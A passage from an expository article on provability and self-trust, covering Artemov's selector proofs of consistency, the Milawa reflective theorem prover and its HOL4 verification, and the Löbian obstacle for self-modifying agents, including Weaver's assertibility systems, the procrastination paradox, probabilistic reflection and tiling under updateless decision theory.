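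Artemov points out that mathematicians already accept proofs of this form. Complete induction lets one assume ψ for all smaller numbers when proving it for x. PA proves this principle separately for each formula ψ, using a method that clearly works for all of them. He argues that anyone who rejects selector proofs must also deny that PA proves complete induction.

Gödel's theorem still holds, since it concerns the single sentence Con(PA), which is ∀x F(x). Deriving ∀x F(x) from ∀x s(x):F(x) would require the quantified rule, which adds theorems. *Provability of Consistency* also includes a lemma by Elijah Gadsby that explains why PA cannot make this step by itself. If all the proofs that s produces used axioms from one finite part of PA, PA would prove ∀x F(x), because it proves reflection for each of its finite parts. The selector for consistency has to use more and more complex truth predicates.

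Artemov concludes that the series F(0), F(1), F(2), … represents consistency better than Con(PA), which fails in some nonstandard models. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) adds that the unprovability of Con(PA) therefore does not settle whether PA can prove itself consistent.

Logicians debated an earlier version of the argument in 2019. In a mailing-list thread called *Provability of Consistency*, Richard Kimberly Heck objected that the proof needs a different truth predicate for each level of complexity, and that PA has no predicate Tr_n with n as a variable. This objection would succeed if PA had to use all these predicates in one argument, but the verification only requires PA to prove that s produces correct proofs. To do this, PA needs to describe the formulas Tr_n, which it can do.

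A more serious objection is that the variable in Con(PA) is meant to range over the ordinary numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when no PA-proof ends in 0 = 1. Nonstandard models explain why PA fails to prove Con(PA), but they do not change its meaning. They also affect every other general statement about numbers, and nobody proposes to replace Goldbach's conjecture with the series of its instances.

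The strongest reason for doubt is a theorem that Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, sets out. For any checkable property F, a weak arithmetic proves that

∀x □_T F(x) ↔ (Con(T) → ∀x F(x)).

For the left-to-right direction, suppose that T is consistent and proves every instance of F. If some F(x) were false, T would also refute it by calculation, contradicting T's consistency. For the right-to-left direction, if F(x) is true, T proves it by calculation. If F(x) is false, the right-hand side implies that T is inconsistent, so T proves F(x) anyway.

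When F(x) is "x does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1", the right-hand side becomes Con(T) → Con(T), so the statement that T proves every instance is no stronger than a tautology. Weaver's two-case argument that T proves every instance also works as a crude selector.

Artemov rules out this selector by requiring that the program come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. The program that uses truth predicates meets this requirement, but it also works for PA + ¬Con(PA), which, like PA, proves each finite set of its axioms consistent. PA + ¬Con(PA) would therefore have a selector proof of its own consistency, even though it proves itself inconsistent.

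*Provability of Consistency* claims the practical benefit that trusting PA's consistency requires only checking one finite certificate. Checking the certificate establishes that PA proves ∀x s(x):F(x). To conclude that PA is consistent, one must also believe this theorem, so the certificate cannot reassure someone who doubts PA.

Selector proofs are still useful for comparing theories. By Gadsby's theorem, T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). PA therefore has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed. It has one for PA plus the slow consistency of PA, which counts only the slow proofs described earlier. Gadsby also lists Goodstein's theorem among the statements that have selector proofs in PA but no ordinary ones.

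### Milawa

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his 2009 dissertation, puts the conversion of proofs to practical use. Its logic is a first-order theory of recursive functions with induction up to ε0. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of those lines define the original proof checker, which accepts only proofs written out in full from the logic's basic rules.

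Because such proofs are very long, the kernel has a command called "switch", which replaces the current checker with one that the user has defined. The kernel obeys only if the user has already proved the new checker's *fidelity claim*, with the current checker verifying the proof:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then some p is a proof of φ that the original checker accepts.

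The rule "from A ∨ B infer B ∨ A" shows how users prove such claims. The original checker lacks this rule, but three lines do the same work:

1. A ∨ B, which is given.
2. ¬A ∨ A, a basic axiom scheme.
3. B ∨ A, by the cut rule, which infers B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C.

Davis wrote a function that adds these steps to any proof of A ∨ B, and proved in Milawa's logic that the output is always a valid proof of B ∨ A. This function is Artemov's program f. After the switch, the new checker accepts the inference as a single step and never runs the function.

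The fidelity claim asserts only that an original proof exists, so the switch command works like Parikh's rule and needs the same assumption, that the logic is Σ1-sound. Suppose the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ. The logic can confirm this by calculation, so with the fidelity claim it proves □φ, which means that the original checker accepts some proof of φ. If the logic is Σ1-sound, such a proof exists, and the extension is conservative. If the logic were consistent but proved □⊥, it would also prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything, and switching to that checker would make Milawa inconsistent.

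Milawa avoids the collapse of the self-referring rule because every fidelity claim refers to the original checker, no matter how many times Milawa has switched checkers. Later checkers accept shorter proofs of the same theorems.

### Climbing the levels

Davis wanted Milawa to accept whole proof strategies, such as rewriting a formula with a library of known equations, as single steps. He first planned the correctness proofs in ACL2, an established prover with a similar logic. These proofs would have been too large if written out in full for the original checker, so he divided the work into levels. Level 1 is the original checker, and its proofs establish that level 2 is faithful. Level 2 allows shorter proofs, which establish that level 3 is faithful, and so on up to level 11.

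Level 2 adds 26 simple rules of propositional logic. Proving its fidelity took 4,188 theorems, and the proofs fill 1.7 gigabytes. To measure what the levels save, Davis and Myreen took one theorem from the project and had the system construct its proof at each level. Some of the results were:

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (million memory cells) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
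| 1 | Original rules only | Construction failed after using 25 gigabytes | – |
| 2 | Propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | Full splitting into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional equations | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional equations | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining strategies | 27 | 163 |

The whole ascent involves 13,563 theorems. The proofs take up 8.4 gigabytes as separate files, or 4 gigabytes as a single file with repeated parts abbreviated. Conservative extensions can make a great practical difference, as one might expect from Parikh's speed-up theorem, and here they do so for proofs that somebody wanted.

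### Checking the kernel from outside

The fidelity proofs reduce trust in level 11 to trust in the kernel, but they give no reason to trust the kernel itself. Magnus Myreen and Davis supplied one with HOL4, a separate proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL), which is considerably stronger than Milawa's. They proved three things in HOL4:

- Every theorem of Milawa's logic is true in a formally defined semantics.
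- The kernel's source code follows the logic.
- Jitawa, a Lisp system that they built to run Milawa, executes the source code correctly.

The first proof uses induction over the ordinals up to ε0, because Milawa's logic has a rule for such induction. The second has to connect the logic with the running program, because a fidelity claim is about a function as the logic defines it, while the kernel runs a Lisp program of the same name. The kernel therefore creates the function and the program from one definition. Some functions in the logic pick an object with a given property, if there is one. No program computes these functions, so their Lisp versions stop with an error.

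The combined theorem covers the prover down to its machine code. If a run ends, either it has stopped with an error message or every theorem it has printed is true. This holds for every switch to a new proof checker, including ones nobody has tried. The verification uncovered two small bugs, neither of which seemed to allow a false theorem. Myreen and Davis's earlier conference paper, also titled *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, puts the kernel at about 2,000 lines. Jitawa has 8,200 lines of verified machine code and takes five days to run through all the levels, about eight times as long as a standard Lisp system.

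The theorem still relies on HOL4 and its logic, on a formal model of part of the x86 instruction set, and on the processor behaving as the model describes. The input and output routines are unverified, as are the roughly 200 lines of C and 200 lines of assembly code that set up the memory and start Jitawa. Someone also has to read the formal semantics and agree that it captures the intended meaning of Milawa's formulas.

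Milawa proves that each new checker is as reliable as the original, but it does not prove its own soundness. A stronger theory proves that the original checker is sound, as in the rising hierarchy.

### Larger models and recent work

A prover based on HOL can also prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for its own logic, given a new assumption. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar did this in HOL4 in 2015 by assuming a large cardinal, which provides a set big enough to contain a model of HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in this model. For a given φ, their program proves that φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it, so if φ is provable, then φ holds.

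By Löb's theorem, HOL can prove this implication without such an assumption only if it already proves φ. The result is therefore stronger than Milawa's switch command and, unlike that command, is not conservative. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite supply of ever larger models. Each use of reflection uses up one model, much as it lowers κ by one in T_κ.

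Some provers have since been used to verify checkers for their own logics. In work published in 2025, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to write a checker for the core of Coq's logic and to prove that it accepts exactly what the rules allow. Their proof takes as an axiom that every computation in this logic ends. This implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem they could not have expected to prove the axiom in Coq.

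A 2026 system by Bryan Ford, whose logic lacks the law of excluded middle, derives a single sentence that expresses consistency. *Provability of Consistency* points out that the derivation needs an additional rule, which makes the original system stronger.

Artemov believes his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying provers and AI systems. But Gödel's theorem never prevented a prover from verifying that a program follows the rules of a given logic, which is what Milawa and the Coq project do. The theorem limits what a prover can establish about the consistency of the logic, and to establish consistency, Coq needed an axiom and Milawa needed HOL4.

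## Agents that act on their own proofs

A prover that relies on an earlier proof only prints another theorem. An agent may do something irreversible. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper considers an agent with a theory T, which now also describes the agent's surroundings, and a goal that a sentence γ expresses. The agent performs an action b only after finding a T-proof of

b → γ,

where b also stands for the sentence "the agent performs b".

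One possible action is to build a second agent with the same theory, goal and rule, and to hand over control to it. The first agent usually cannot predict what its successor will do, since an agent that could work out every later decision in advance would have little use for a successor. But it knows the successor's rule, so it can prove that if the successor performs an action c, then □_T(c → γ). To approve the handover, it must get from there to γ, and for that it needs

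□_T(c → γ) → (c → γ)

for every action c that the successor might choose. These are instances of the reflection schema. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves such an instance only if it already proves c → γ, in which case the first agent could have approved c itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It also affects an agent that rewrites its own code, because the rewritten agent is a successor.

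An agent that reasons in one theory of the rising hierarchy can approve a successor that uses a lower, weaker one. Each handover goes down at least one level, so the line of successors must end. Later agents can also prove less. If T_0 is PA, for example, an agent left with T_0 cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which all its ancestors could.

### Four problems of trust

Weaver begins with an easier case, in which only one machine acts. It reasons in a system S and may perform some action once it has proved a sentence φ. He describes four situations in which the machine seems entitled to act but is not. Here □ stands for provability in S.

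- *Naturalistic trust.* An assistant that also reasons in S reports that it has proved φ. The machine now knows □φ, but not φ.
- *Reflective trust.* The machine proves □φ by itself, but the proof of φ is too long to write out. Solovay's sentence Φ, which has a short proof of its provability and no feasible proof, is an example.
- *Reflectively coherent trust.* The action requires ∀n φ(n), and the machine has proved only ∀n □φ(n). A machine that reasons in PA is in this position if φ(n) is "the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0".
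- *Disjunctive trust.* The machine proves φ ∨ □φ. Suppose it receives a garbled message, from which it can tell only that either a sensor has confirmed φ or the assistant has proved φ.

The designers can solve the first two problems by letting □φ license whatever φ licenses. This rule does not make S inconsistent, because it is an instruction about when to act and adds no theorems to S. It does not help with reflectively coherent trust, because ∀n □φ(n) does not imply □∀n φ(n), and it does not help with disjunctive trust either.

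Weaver shows that an agent can go wrong under the more permissive instruction to delete every □ from a theorem and act on what remains. PA proves the second incompleteness theorem in the form □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1). Without the boxes, this becomes Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which is false if PA is consistent.

He has the machine reason in T_A, the system with an assertibility predicate, and adds the rule that if φ licenses an action, so does A⌜φ⌝. When □ means provability in T_A, this rule handles all four problems.

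| Problem | What T_A derives |
|---|---|
| Naturalistic and reflective trust | □φ → A⌜φ⌝ |
| Reflectively coherent trust | ∀n □φ(n) → ∀n A⌜φ(n)⌝ → A⌜∀n φ(n)⌝ |
| Disjunctive trust | φ ∨ □φ → φ ∨ A⌜φ⌝ → A⌜φ⌝ |

The first step in each row uses the theorem that everything provable in T_A is assertible. In the second row, the next step combines infinitely many assertible instances into one assertible generalisation, and in the third it uses capture. The counterexample to deleting boxes causes no trouble here because T_A can replace □φ by A⌜φ⌝ only in one direction and has no general way to infer A⌜φ → ψ⌝ from A⌜φ⌝ → A⌜ψ⌝.

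If T is sound, the licensing rule never lets the machine act on a false arithmetical sentence. But for some unsound theories T, including some that are Σ1-sound, T_A proves A⌜0 = 1⌝, and the rule then licenses every action that has a licensing condition. The designers must therefore be confident that T is sound, which the machine cannot check for them.

### Handing over control

If the second machine also acts, the first must approve in advance every judgement the second might make. Weaver notes that designers can avoid this problem by allowing the second machine only to prove theorems. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean placing part of its code off limits.

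The licensing rule alone is not enough for delegation. Suppose both agents may perform an action b on a proof of b → γ or of A⌜b → γ⌝, and the second will perform some action c because it has proved c → γ. The first agent can then show that c → γ is assertible. By capture, c is assertible too, and so A⌜γ⌝ follows. If b is the action of building the second agent, the first has proved b → A⌜γ⌝. Its licence requires A⌜b → γ⌝, which T_A cannot in general derive from b → A⌜γ⌝.

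Accepting b → A⌜γ⌝ as sufficient grounds for both agents to act does not solve the problem. The first agent would then derive A⌜A⌜γ⌝⌝ from the second agent's grounds for acting, and each further handover would add another A.

Weaver makes room for the extra A by giving each agent its own licensing condition. He adds constants κ_1, κ_2, κ_3 and so on, with the axioms

κ_i = κ_{i+1} + 1.

Agent i may perform b if it proves b → A^{κ_i}⌜γ⌝, where the superscript gives the number of occurrences of A in front of γ. To approve agent 2, agent 1 reasons as follows:

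1. Agent 2, once built, will perform some action c. This is an assumption that agent 1 must be able to prove.
2. □(c → A^{κ_2}⌜γ⌝), by agent 2's licensing condition.
3. A⌜c → A^{κ_2}⌜γ⌝⌝, because every theorem is assertible.
4. A⌜c⌝, from line 1 by capture.
5. A⌜A^{κ_2}⌜γ⌝⌝, from lines 3 and 4.
6. A^{κ_1}⌜γ⌝, because κ_1 = κ_2 + 1.

Agent 2 can approve agent 3 in the same way, and so on without end. All the agents reason in the same system. Weaver regards their licensing conditions as effectively equivalent because no κ_i has a definite value, even though the conditions seem to become stricter with each generation.

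A consistent base system stays consistent when the new constants are added, because ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of the axioms, although they cannot satisfy all of them at once, since κ_1, κ_2, κ_3, … would have to decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ_1 as an unspecified very large number. He admits that the solution is nonstandard and suspects that any solution to the problem in its present form would be too.

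He also assumes, without proof, that his theorems about T_A carry over to the system with these constants. Even if they do, the safety theorem guarantees that γ is true only when the system proves Aᵏ⌜γ⌝ for some ordinary number k, so it does not apply to A^{κ_1}⌜γ⌝. Although Agent 1 is licensed to act, someone outside the system cannot conclude from this that the goal will be achieved.

### Safe for κ steps

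The theory T_κ supports a similar argument with a better guarantee, provided that the goal is for nothing to go wrong. Let Safe(t, k) mean "nothing goes wrong during the k steps that begin at time t". Safe(t, 0) is trivially true. An agent that acts at time t performs b only if it has a T_κ-proof of

b → Safe(t, κ).

Suppose that b is the action of building a successor with the same theory and rule, which will act at time t + 1. The parent can prove each of these lines, where □ stands for provability in T_κ:

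1. The successor will perform some action c for which □(c → Safe(t+1, κ)).
2. If κ > 0, a reflection axiom gives c → Safe(t+1, κ−1).
3. Since the successor performs c, the κ−1 steps from time t + 1 are safe.
4. Building the successor does no harm at time t, so Safe(t, κ) holds.
5. If κ = 0, Safe(t, κ) holds trivially.

The parent has therefore proved b → Safe(t, κ) without assuming that κ > 0. Reflection uses up one unit of κ, but one step of time has also passed. These two changes cancel, so every generation can use the same theory and rule.

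If T is sound, including its assumptions about the world, every theorem of T_κ is true whichever natural number κ names. The parent's theorem therefore guarantees any finite number of safe steps, so nothing ever goes wrong. This last inference does not work for Weaver's constants, because no ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms for them.

### The procrastination paradox

This method does not work when the goal is for something to happen eventually. "Nothing goes wrong in the next 0 steps" is trivially true, but "someone presses the button in the next 0 steps" is false.

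Imagine an endless line of agents, one for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on, whose shared goal is that one of them should press a button. Agent i reasons in a theory U_i and presses the button unless U_i proves that a later agent will. (We ignore the time that the search for a proof takes.) Suppose that each U_i contains PA and has reflection for U_{i+1}, so that the agents trust their successors without loss. Let E_i be the sentence "some agent after agent i presses the button". U_i proves E_i by considering two cases:

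1. If agent i + 1 presses the button, E_i is true.
2. If agent i + 1 does not press it, then U_{i+1} proves E_{i+1}. By reflection for U_{i+1}, E_{i+1} is true, and so E_i is true.

Each agent finds this proof and leaves the button alone. Nobody ever presses it, and every E_i is false.

Every theory in the line therefore proves a falsehood. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports the general theorem, due to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, all of them have only nonstandard models. In a model of U_0, some agent presses the button, but at a time greater than every ordinary natural number. Herreshoff's guarded hierarchy is consistent if ZF is, but agents that used it would still never press the button.

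Some kinds of trust avoid the paradox. Fallenstein shows that a descending sequence of sound theories N_0, N_1, N_2, …, in which each proves only the consistency of the next, is enough for goals that are Π1 sentences. "Do not destroy the world" is such a goal if a calculation can determine, for any given time, whether the world still exists. The theories become weaker along the sequence, since N_n proves Con(N_{n+1}) and N_{n+1} does not. But the ordinals that measure their strength cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

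Some endless lines of agents can also pursue goals that are Σ1 sentences. In Pakhomov and Walsh's descending sequence, every theory is Σ1-sound and proves that the next one is too. If the agents limit their searches so that a calculation can determine what each one does, then "someone presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence. If any theory in the sequence proves that sentence, someone does press the button, because the theory is Σ1-sound.

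T_κ blocks the faulty reasoning differently. The parent needs κ > 0 to infer that someone presses the button from a proof that the successor's action leads to it being pressed, and it cannot prove that κ > 0. Weaver's κ_i do not block the reasoning, because line 1 of his derivation requires only that agent 2 do something, and building agent 3 meets that requirement.

Readers of the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questioned whether the paradox matters. One pointed out that the agents' reasoning is a recursion without a base case, which cannot happen in a finite universe or if the first agent imposes an order in which every line of successors ends. A deadline does this. If someone must press the button within 100 steps, the agents can use T_100, T_99 and so on down to T_0, which are all sound if T is. Others replied that a person sees at once that waiting for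 ever is a mistake, and that an account of good reasoning should explain why. The paradox is also a useful test because it makes a failure of soundness visible as a bad decision.

### Giving up introspection

Löb's theorem is also a problem for logics in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), such a logic "crashes" if it yields Löb's theorem for an operator that is also supposed to be truthful or consistent. The logic yields the theorem if the agent can form self-referential sentences and the operator satisfies the three derivability conditions. For belief, the third condition is Bφ → BBφ, called positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.

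The standard logic of belief satisfies all three conditions and also has the axiom ¬B⊥, that the agent does not believe a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes ⊥, just as a theory that proves its own consistency proves ⊥. Ahrenbach finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and in a combined system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann.

His two replacements drop positive introspection. In one, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it doesn't know φ. In the other, which is weaker, it must not know that it doesn't know φ. The agent may therefore think that one of its beliefs amounts to knowledge, but need not be certain.

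Dropping positive introspection (D3) works in principle for belief. Feferman's altered proof predicate shows that D1, D2 and a provable consistency statement can coexist with self-reference when D3 fails. The same repair fails for knowledge, because Ahrenbach keeps the axiom Kφ → φ and the rule "from φ infer Kφ". By Montague's theorem, which does not require introspection, these are inconsistent together if the agent can form a liar sentence for K. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can form self-referential sentences. If we exclude such sentences, keeping positive introspection is also consistent, as epistemic arithmetic shows.

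### Giving up certainty

An agent might instead assign probabilities to sentences. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, if □φ means "φ has probability at least 0.9", D2 fails, because φ and φ → ψ can each have probability 0.9 while ψ has probability 0.8.

In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a reflection principle for probabilities. Let Pr assign a probability to every sentence of a language that has a symbol for Pr itself. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, the principle requires:

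if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

The system thus describes its own probabilities with certainty to any finite precision, but not exactly. Consider a liar sentence λ that is equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1. If Pr(λ) were less than 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to λ, making Pr(λ) equal to 1. So Pr(λ) is 1. The system then also assigns probability 1 to the false statement that Pr(λ) < 1, but it does the same for the statement that Pr(λ) exceeds 0.999, or any other number below 1, so its error is smaller than any positive number.

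To prove that some Pr satisfies the principle, start from a consistent theory T that has no axioms about the symbol for Pr:

1. Call an assignment coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem of T probability 1. The coherent assignments form a compact set, and any weighted average of two of them is also coherent.
2. For each coherent Pr, let F(Pr) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form a < Pr(φ) < b. This set is not empty. Interpret the symbol for Pr as Pr itself in a suitable model of T, and give probability 1 to whatever is true there. Averages of members of F(Pr) also belong to it.
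3. F behaves well under limits. Suppose that a sequence of assignments converges to Pr. If a < Pr(φ) < b, the same inequality holds for all assignments from some point in the sequence on, because it is strict. So if members of their F-sets converge, the limit belongs to F(Pr).
4. These are the conditions of an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which supplies a Pr that belongs to F(Pr). This Pr satisfies the reflection principle.

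Step 3 would fail for exact values. The argument also gives no method of computing Pr.

According to the post on reflective oracles, Christiano's system still fails the procrastination test. The post shows the same failure in a simpler setting. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Suppose that each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. If the probability that agent i or a later agent presses were below 1, the probability that a later agent presses would also be below 1, so agent i would have to press. That would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. Every consistent oracle therefore assigns probability 1 to someone pressing the button, which is compatible with nobody pressing it. Fallenstein suggests making the agents care less about later times, so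 that sufficiently late actions have little effect on how well they do.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences as it computes for longer. If these probabilities are used as prices for bets, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. This implies a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, the algorithm now gives φ a probability of at least about p. The error in this approximation approaches zero as the algorithm runs. This justifies deferring to later probabilities, which result from more computation, but it does not guarantee that any particular later belief is true.

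### Expected utility instead of proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, also define trust without requiring proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which means that each agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations.

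In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. This agent has no reason to modify itself if rewards depend only on outward behaviour, because for any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour. But we learn little about trust from this result, because the policy leaves nothing for a later self to decide.

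In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately. It can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that an agent must choose twice between a green and a red button, and receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. Demski and colleagues assume that such traps are absent and that each self-modification changes only one later response. They then show that no self-modifying action is better than every ordinary one:

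1. Forcing a later response is worth as much as performing an outwardly identical harmless action now, given that the later response will be the forced one.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a later response.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it knows only that the later response will be "whichever one belongs to the best combination".
4. Without traps, that response is the one its own rule will choose. The agent knows that it follows the rule, so it already expects this and gains nothing by forcing it.

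Step 3 requires the agent to estimate the value of its response as highly as if it knew which response it would choose, though it does not need to know this. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call the assumption rather strong. The proof also relies on expectations about the agent's own expectations. Christiano's framework could make sense of these, but it is not computationally feasible. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction instead, but so far they have conjectures rather than a theorem.

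Demski no longer works on the proof-based approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious than those needed to get around Löb's theorem. He also considers expected value a better description of how agents choose, and would rather prove that a whole system is safe than have the system prove a safety condition for each action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, where he hopes to use Payor's lemma, which says that if □(□φ → φ) → φ is a theorem, then so is φ. The lemma's proof needs only D1 and D2, and doesn't use a self-referential sentence.

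Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a programming agent that modifies its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for requiring proofs again, now that verification tools and language models have improved. Each modification would have to come with a proof, so that one could establish properties of the system even while it changes.
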